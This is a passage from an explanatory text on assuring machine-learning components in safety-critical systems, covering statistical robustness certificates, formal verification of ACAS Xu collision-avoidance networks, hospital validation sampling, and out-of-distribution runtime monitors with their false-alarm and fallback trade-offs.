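2. For each copy, record the highest confidence that the model gives to any wrong answer.
3. Check that these values follow a normal distribution, rescaling them if necessary.
4. From their mean μ and standard deviation s, calculate the probability that the confidence in a wrong answer exceeds a threshold t: p = 1 − Φ((t − μ)/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
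5. Repeat this for n images, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general rule about averages. If α is the accepted chance that the limit is too low, then

upper limit = average p + √(ln(1/α) / 2n).

With 10,000 images and α = 1%, the margin is 1.5%. Levy and Perl point out that developers can calculate the necessary sample size in advance. For a limit of 10⁻⁹ at this confidence level, the formula requires at least 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. Testing them at a million images a second would take about 73,000 years. The method is practical for limits of around 1%, which require at least 23,000 images, but not for the aviation target that inspired it. The braking example contains no measured failure rates.

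Using the normal distribution to calculate the probability of such a rare failure also means extending a fitted curve far beyond the data, as with the pendulum. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to six standard deviations above the mean, while 1,000 disturbed copies will rarely include anything beyond about three and a half. Levy and Perl accept that random disturbances can also miss a narrow but dangerous set of inputs.

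When language models are given text with typing errors, the values often fail the check for a normal distribution, so the guarantee no longer holds. The estimates can still be good. In one exhaustive comparison, they were within 0.17 points of the true rates. A regulator could restrict the certificate to disturbances that pass the check, but would have to record which disturbances are excluded.

The certificate also doesn't cover images that the model gets wrong without any disturbance, since the method starts from correct answers. Only a separate test would reveal that a braking system misses 3% of pedestrians in clear pictures. If the developer updates the model, the certificate lapses and the tests have to start again.

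### Proving what a collision-avoidance network will do

A proof covers every input in a stated range, so it can rule out rare failures that a sample could miss. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid a collision. Its designers had replaced a table of more than two gigabytes with 45 networks totalling less than three megabytes. Earlier versions of the system had been tested in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations can't rule out bad advice between the tested points.

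Each network has 300 ReLU units. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

One property concerns an aircraft that is straight ahead and approaching. In feet, radians and feet per second, its conditions are:

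- distance between 1,500 and 1,800
- direction to the other aircraft between −0.06 and 0.06
- difference in heading at least 3.10, which is almost directly opposite
- own speed at least 980, and the other aircraft's at least 960.

Under these conditions, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The solver looks for a counterexample, an input that meets the conditions but violates this property. If it establishes that none exists, it has proved the property.

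A network with one input and two ReLU units shows how this works:

y = 2 max(0, x) − 3 max(0, x − 1), for x from 0 to 2.

Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 2. Since x is never negative, the first unit outputs x. If x is at most 1, the second unit outputs 0, so y = 2x, which is at most 2. If x is at least 1, y = 2x − 3(x − 1) = 3 − x, which is also at most 2. The property therefore holds in both cases. If the property were that y never exceeds 1.5, the solver could return x = 0.9 as a counterexample, because y would be 1.8.

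With 300 units, there could be 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids most of them by working out which units can have only one case, and considers both cases for a unit only when it has to. Once it had considered both cases for about 10% of the units, it could often work out the rest. The problem is still NP-complete, so in the worst case the time probably grows exponentially with the size of the network.

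The solver proved the head-on property for all 42 networks to which it applied, taking about eight hours in total. Another property required a network that had previously advised a weak left turn to either repeat that advice or report no conflict when the aircraft were far apart vertically. The solver found a counterexample after 11 hours. Simulations had already shown signs of this fault, which the developers planned to correct by retraining.

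A third property failed for 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers then decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. A counterexample shows that a network violates a property, and people have to decide whether to change the network or the property.

### How large a network can solvers handle?

By 2026 the ACAS Xu questions had become easy for verification tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 questions, with a limit of about two minutes per question. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

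The best tools calculate limits on each layer's output, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes. In the small example above, treating the two units separately gives an upper limit of 2 × 2 − 3 × 0 = 4 for y. That is too loose to prove that y never exceeds 2, so an incomplete tool would return "unknown". A complete tool would split the problem at x = 1 and repeat the calculation, and given enough time it would reach a definite answer.

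*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) reports that tools had handled networks with up to a million neurons. In the 2026 competition, one tool proved all 18 properties of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, roughly 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. These properties concerned small changes to individual pictures, affecting anywhere from one pixel to every pixel.

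Other networks remain difficult despite being much smaller. The vision transformers in the competition had at most 76,000 parameters, far fewer than those in ordinary use. The overall winner proved 123 of their 200 properties, though another tool reported proofs of all 200. No tool proved any of the 45 properties for the networks that recognise traffic signs, which had up to 1.8 million parameters. The best tool found counterexamples to 36 of them.

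Memory is another limit, because standard tools keep a network's weights and the bounds they calculate on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the weights across two processors, which cut peak memory by 34–39% for wide networks without changing the results. The tools also make mistakes. In the main part of the competition, the winner gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the fourth-placed tool gave 94. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce proofs that another program can check.

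Exact methods can also test statistical ones. Levy and Perl cite a comparison on ACAS Xu networks in which their underlying method came within 1% of the exact failure probabilities in less than 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours. That accuracy is useful for common failures, but 1% is ten million times as large as 10⁻⁹.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the properties that someone wrote down. In the head-on property, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and are at most 1,800 feet apart, so they would meet in less than a second. Proving that the network will not report "clear of conflict" at that point does not show that its earlier advice would have kept them apart. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with an analysis of how the aircraft move. The combined analysis would still depend on the assumptions that the sensors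 are accurate and that the aircraft follows the advice.

The inputs to ACAS Xu are also unusually easy to describe, because an engineer can write "straight ahead" as a range of angles. Nobody can write "this picture contains a pedestrian" as a range of pixel values. Most proofs about images therefore start from a picture with a known label and show that small changes in brightness do not alter the answer, but they do not cover a pedestrian in a different position.

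One alternative is to connect the network to an image generator. A competition problem does this for a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera. The generator uses the aircraft's position, heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings to draw the camera's view. The problem's 60 properties required the controller to stay close to a simpler model. Nine tools settled all 60 and proved 59 of them. These proofs cover every view the generator can draw, so they support using a real camera only if its views are similar enough to the generated ones.

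### A worked example: a new scanner

Suppose a hospital that uses a model to flag collapsed lungs on chest X-rays is about to replace its scanner. Its register lists the assumption that the model works with the new scanner, but this is too vague to test. The hospital therefore requires 95% confidence that the model misses no more than 5% of collapsed lungs on images from the new scanner.

The test has to include enough patients with the condition. If the true miss rate were 5%, the probability of c or fewer misses among n such patients would be

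Σ C(n, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to c,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k patients from n. The hospital needs this probability to be 5% or less, so that a model at the limit would rarely pass. If it allows no misses, it needs 59 patients, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. But so small a test would usually reject a good model:

| Patients with a collapsed lung | Misses allowed | Chance that a model with a 2% miss rate passes |
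|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% |
| 181 | 4 | 70% |
| 336 | 10 | 92% |

The hospital chooses 336 patients. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 600 even if the model missed none of them, so it would be a poor choice for this test.

If 4% of chest X-rays show a collapsed lung, the hospital needs about 8,400 X-rays, or eight weeks' worth at 150 a day. During that time the model runs silently, and radiologists diagnose every patient without seeing its output. The roughly 8,000 images without a collapsed lung are more than enough to measure false alarms. The hospital decides in advance what it will do with each result:

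| Misses out of 336 | Measured miss rate | 95% upper limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.1% | 3.9% | Use the model with the new scanner, at the settings tested |
| 12 | 3.6% | 5.7% | Do not use it yet, because the miss rate may be above 5% |
| 30 | 8.9% | 12% | Reject the assumption and ask the supplier to adapt the model |

The hospital should plan any second sample before the test begins. If staff respond to 12 misses by adding patients until the model passes, each extra look at the results raises the chance that a bad model will pass by luck. If the supplier adapts the model, the new version should be tested on new images, since its developers may have used the old ones to correct it.

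Even with 7 misses, the hospital should check which patients the model missed. If 6 of the 7 were among 40 patients X-rayed lying down, the miss rate in that group would be 15%. The hospital could then use the model only for patients X-rayed upright, and run a separate test before extending it to the others.

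## Can a system detect that it has left its validity range?

A hospital that uses a model only for patients X-rayed upright has to apply that restriction to every image. A program could read the patient's position from the image's record and block the model for anyone lying down. Such a program is a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether the system should use the model's output. When the monitor rejects an output, the system switches to a fallback, such as sending the image to a radiologist without the model's opinion. Position is easy to check because it is in the record. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one unlike the training data, is much harder to recognise when nobody knows in advance how it will differ.

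### What a monitor can check

Ordinary sensors can measure many operating conditions. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a monitor for a self-parking car that measures light, rain, fog and speed and sorts each into classes. For example, rain is heavy above 0.77 centimetres an hour, and fog is in the worst class when visibility is below 60 metres. The monitor uses a network of linked probabilities to combine these readings with evidence about the model and its data, and estimates how far the car can rely on its obstacle detector at that moment.

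The researchers also used simulated drives to refine the limits automatically. Under certain lighting conditions, the rules excluded speeds just above 44 km/h but allowed speeds above 57 km/h unless the rain was very heavy. This is probably a quirk of the simulations, and an engineer can notice it because the rules are readable.

A model can fail even when every measured condition is within its limits. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operational design domain, but a rare European sign is inside it, and the model may still not have learned that sign because the training images included too few examples. Sensors for weather and location would not reveal this gap.

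A monitor can also examine the input itself, for example by measuring how bright or blurred an image is. Or it can run several models and raise an alarm when their answers differ. This can expose behaviour that depends on chance in training, but not a shortcut that all the models share. A version that needs less computation, called dropout, runs one network repeatedly with different units switched off at random.

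Finally, a monitor can compare the network's internal features with those the training data produced. The runway study's detector did this, accepting an image only if enough expected features were active.

### Measuring the distance from the training data

A widely used detector of this last kind comes from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). It measures the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each difference from the training data by how much the training data themselves vary. The usual version works as follows:

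1. Run the training images through the network and record the features, φ(x), that it calculates just before its final scores.
2. Average the features for each class c to get a typical point, μ_c.
3. Calculate the covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each feature varies around these averages and which features vary together.
4. For a new input x, calculate its distance from each class: d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).
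5. Take the smallest of these distances, and reject the input if it is above a threshold. Developers often choose a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 10. An input that differs from the class average by a on the first feature and b on the second has a distance of a²/1 + b²/100. A difference of 5 on the first feature alone gives a distance of 25, while the same difference on the second alone gives 0.25. If the features follow a normal distribution, 95% of familiar inputs have a distance below 6, so a detector with a threshold of 6 would reject only the first input.

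The covariance also gives unusual combinations of feature values a larger distance. If both features have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, an input 2 above average on both has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 4, compared with 80 for an input 2 above average on one and 2 below on the other.

The Mahalanobis distance method assumes that each class's features follow a normal distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that many image classifiers violate both assumptions. In some networks, the overall size of the features varied greatly, and images with small features had small distances whether or not they were familiar. Plain black images could therefore pass as familiar. Dividing each image's features by their size largely solved this problem. Across 44 classifiers, with the threshold set to accept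 95% of familiar images, the original method missed an average of 42.5% of unfamiliar images and the corrected method missed 34.9%.

### How well do detectors work on realistic changes?

Medical images are a harder test, because an unfamiliar scan can look much like a familiar one. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets. The underlying networks classified tumour cells, surgical instruments and brain scans. The moderately unfamiliar images included other types of cancer, other instruments and brains damaged by strokes. The table shows the average share of these images that each detector missed when it accepted 95% of familiar ones.

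| Detector | Unfamiliar images missed |
|---|---|
| Distances from many layers of the network | 12% |
| Distance from one late layer | 51% |
| The network's confidence in its answer | 92% |
| Dropout | 92% |

A detector that rejected 5% of images at random would miss 95% of the unfamiliar ones, so the last two were almost useless. Confidence was a poor guide partly because it could rise on unfamiliar images. The surgical network's average confidence was 79% when it labelled familiar images as a grasper, but 94% when it gave that label to images of robotic instruments operating on pigs.

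Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the much better figure of 12% may be misleading. Developers of that detector need examples of unfamiliar images to decide how much weight to give each layer. The detector also seems to have relied heavily on differences between scanners and other changes in basic appearance. It did much worse when the type of tumour changed but the scanner and hospital did not.

A detector can also miss the changes that do the most harm. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a skin cancer classifier on pictures without ink, then tested 40 detectors on pictures with ink. The Mahalanobis detector's AUC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the colour of skin lesions, than for black ink. Yet black ink reduced the classifier's accuracy by 9 percentage points, and purple ink, which also differs in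 colour from the lesions, reduced it by 20.

The scaling in the distance formula may explain this. Changes in ink colour tended to affect features that already varied widely in the training data, and the formula gives differences in such features little weight. The researchers used pictures containing colour charts to identify the features most sensitive to colour. Removing those features narrowed the gap between ink colours, but someone first had to suspect that colour was the problem.

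Developers can't assume that the detector that did best in someone else's test will do best in theirs. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports that the best detector changed in 7 of 13 settings. In *SABRE* (2026), some detectors that did well on ordinary photographs did worse than chance on tissue images, rating familiar tissue as stranger than outliers. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) reports that when a change in conditions, such as weather, affected familiar and unfamiliar objects alike, some detectors could barely tell them apart.

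An alarm doesn't necessarily mean that the model is failing. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes four datasets, including one on hospital readmissions, on which accuracy fell by less than 5 points even though five standard detectors could easily distinguish the new data from the old. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined models that give a set of possible answers meant to include the right one with a stated probability. Tests detected a shift in all eight of the main tasks, but the correlation between their results and the drop in how often the sets included the right answer was at most 0.19.

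### A monitor for an air taxi

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center have tested a monitor in flight. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, used a drone to represent an air taxi coming in to land. A neural network searched the camera images for people on the landing site, played by mannequins. The researchers set these limits for the network, based on its training data and their own judgement:

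- height between 20 and 50 metres
- speed of no more than 10 metres per second
- camera within 10 degrees of vertical
- position inside a marked area of the airfield.

They made twelve flights, some deliberately outside these limits, and labelled 587 of the images by hand. Across all flights, the network found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. Within the limits, it found 87%, and 96% of its detections were correct.

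This is good evidence that the limits separated easier images from harder ones. It does not show how much the monitor would help in ordinary use, because the test included extreme cases such as a height of 80 metres. The network also missed 13% of the mannequins when every condition was met, and a monitor that checks only those conditions would raise no alarm. The air taxi could hover for a few seconds to examine more images, but that would not help if the network kept missing the same person.

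On the last flight, the researchers put three layers of clear tape over the lens. The height, speed and camera angle were all within the limits, so only the image could reveal the problem. A separate part of the monitor measured brightness, saturation, contrast and the number of sharp edges. The first three were similar with and without the tape. The edge score was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it, so a threshold between those values could have identified every blurred image. The team had chosen the four measurements after interviewing experts, and if nobody had suggested edges, the monitor could have accepted the blurred images.

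### Why most alarms may be false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when out-of-range inputs are rare. Suppose that 1% of inputs are out of range, and that a detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds of input. Of 10,000 inputs, 100 are out of range, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. The share of alarms that are correct is therefore

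95 / (95 + 495) = 16%.

The detector also misses 5 of the 100 out-of-range inputs, or one in twenty. The result depends strongly on how common such inputs are:

| Share of inputs out of range | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 10% | 68% |

Real detectors may do worse. The single-layer detector on medical images flagged 5% of familiar inputs and missed 51% of unfamiliar ones. At those rates, if 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, only 9% of alarms are correct.

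Whether false alarms are manageable depends on how often inputs arrive. A hospital that takes 150 X-rays a day would get about nine alarms from the 95% detector, one or two of them correct, and a radiologist could check them all. A car whose camera takes ten pictures a second would get an alarm about every two seconds. Designers could make the car respond only to several alarms in a row, but this would delay the response and would remove few false alarms if the same harmless shadow triggered the detector in every picture.

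Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more out-of-range inputs through. Hodge and colleagues therefore recommend that developers set numerical targets for both kinds of error at the start, instead of just asking for "a robust OOD detector". In this example, a detector that catches 95% of out-of-range inputs could flag no more than about 1% of familiar inputs if half of its alarms are to be correct.

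### What happens after an alarm

An alarm makes a system safer only if the system has a safe fallback and enough time to use it. One fallback is a simpler controller that engineers have verified. An industry standard for aircraft, ASTM F3269-21, describes this arrangement, but Torens and colleagues note that it leaves designers to decide when to switch.

How early the monitor must warn depends on how long the backup controller or pilot needs to take over. Suppose an air taxi descends at 2 metres per second, and its person detector is reliable only above 20 metres. If a backup controller needs half a second to take over, the monitor can wait until the aircraft is at 21 metres. A pilot who needs five seconds must get the warning at 30 metres. If the pilot needs 15 seconds to understand the situation, the warning must come at 50 metres, which is the top of the detector's range, so the detector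 would be of no use in the descent. These times are illustrative, and designers would have to measure the real ones with pilots who are not expecting an alarm.

A handover also requires the person to have the information and skill to take over. The crew of Air France 447 received control just when their speed readings had become unreliable. In the German design, the pilot always sees the camera image, along with a warning light and a count of the images rejected in the past 30 seconds. Several levels of warning could give the pilot more time to prepare.

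The system can also refuse to answer, but somebody still has to do the task. A radiologist can read a rejected X-ray later that day, whereas an aircraft can't stop in mid-flight to wait for help. An air taxi that can't confirm that its landing site is clear could hover or fly to another site, but both drain the battery. False alarms at several sites could leave it with nowhere to land.

A system may not need to abandon the model. The National Academies committee suggests that a car unable to identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down as it approaches, which gives the camera a better view and the car more time to stop. At night it could also turn up its headlights.

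Designers must also decide when to let the model take control again. If the system switches back as soon as the alarm stops, it may alternate rapidly between the two controllers and become unstable. If it never switches back, one false alarm disables the model for the rest of the flight. Torens and colleagues point out that frequent alarms require a fallback that does the job almost as well as the model, in which case designers should ask whether they need the model.

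### The National Academies' objection

The committee's main objection is that a detector of unfamiliar inputs depends on an assumption of its own, that the network represents new kinds of object differently from familiar ones. But training teaches a network to represent only what it needs for its task. If the training data never varied in some respect, the network may have learned nothing about it, and a new object that differs only in that respect will look familiar.

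If a change to an image leaves its features φ(x) the same, it also leaves every distance d_c(x) the same, so no threshold can separate the changed image from the original.

Surgical smoke was close to this case in the tests by Gutbrod and colleagues. Even their best detector had trouble recognising images with moderate smoke. The researchers think the network's features barely registered the smoke because its task was to identify instruments and the smoke was often elsewhere in the picture. They expect a network trained to identify organs would have represented the smoke more strongly.

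Developers can test a detector by setting aside some unusual inputs and measuring how many it catches, but the result applies to future surprises only if they resemble the ones in the test. If developers had examples of every surprise, they would usually add them to the training data, and those inputs would no longer be surprises. The committee concludes that the assumption that training data cover the important directions of variation "cannot be checked prior to deployment".

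Some monitors of operating conditions have the same problem. A satellite receiver can establish whether a car is on a motorway, but recognising fog may require a camera and another learned model, which will make its own mistakes. The committee considers these monitors easier to test than general novelty detectors because engineers know which conditions they are looking for. It recommends that independent teams collect the examples used to develop and test the monitors.

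A monitor that checks only a model's inputs cannot detect a change that affects only the correct answer. In the 1990s pneumonia study, for example, if hospitals had stopped sending asthmatics to intensive care, these patients' records on arrival would have looked the same. A hospital could have discovered the effect on accuracy only by comparing the model's predictions with what happened to the patients.

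### What monitoring still achieves

A detector can reduce a known risk even if it misses some cases. In the base-rate example, 1% of all inputs are out of range. Among the 9,410 inputs that the detector accepts, only 5 are out of range, or about 0.05%. The weaker detector, which misses 51% of out-of-range inputs, still reduces their share by almost half. These figures apply only to the kinds of unusual input on which developers measured the detector, not to kinds that it can't represent.

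Monitors are also good at catching gross errors. The Mahalanobis detector almost perfectly separated familiar brain scans from scans of the heart and abdomen, which a hospital might send to the model by mistake. When a separate sensor can measure a known condition, such as an aircraft's height, the monitor does not depend on what the network has learned.

The committee also wants developers to use alarms to improve the model. If a car encounters a new kind of vehicle, developers should collect examples, retrain the detector and adjust how the car responds. This takes weeks or months, so the first car to meet the new vehicle still relies on its fallback.

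Retraining does not always restore reliability. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* reports the effect of quarterly retraining on three tasks where reliability had fallen badly. The share of answer sets that included the right answer rose by 18.9 points on one task and 15.5 on another, though either gain could have been due to chance. On the third, it rose only from 0% to 2.2%. After retraining a model, engineers must also recalculate the averages and covariance behind a distance detector, because the features it measures will have changed.
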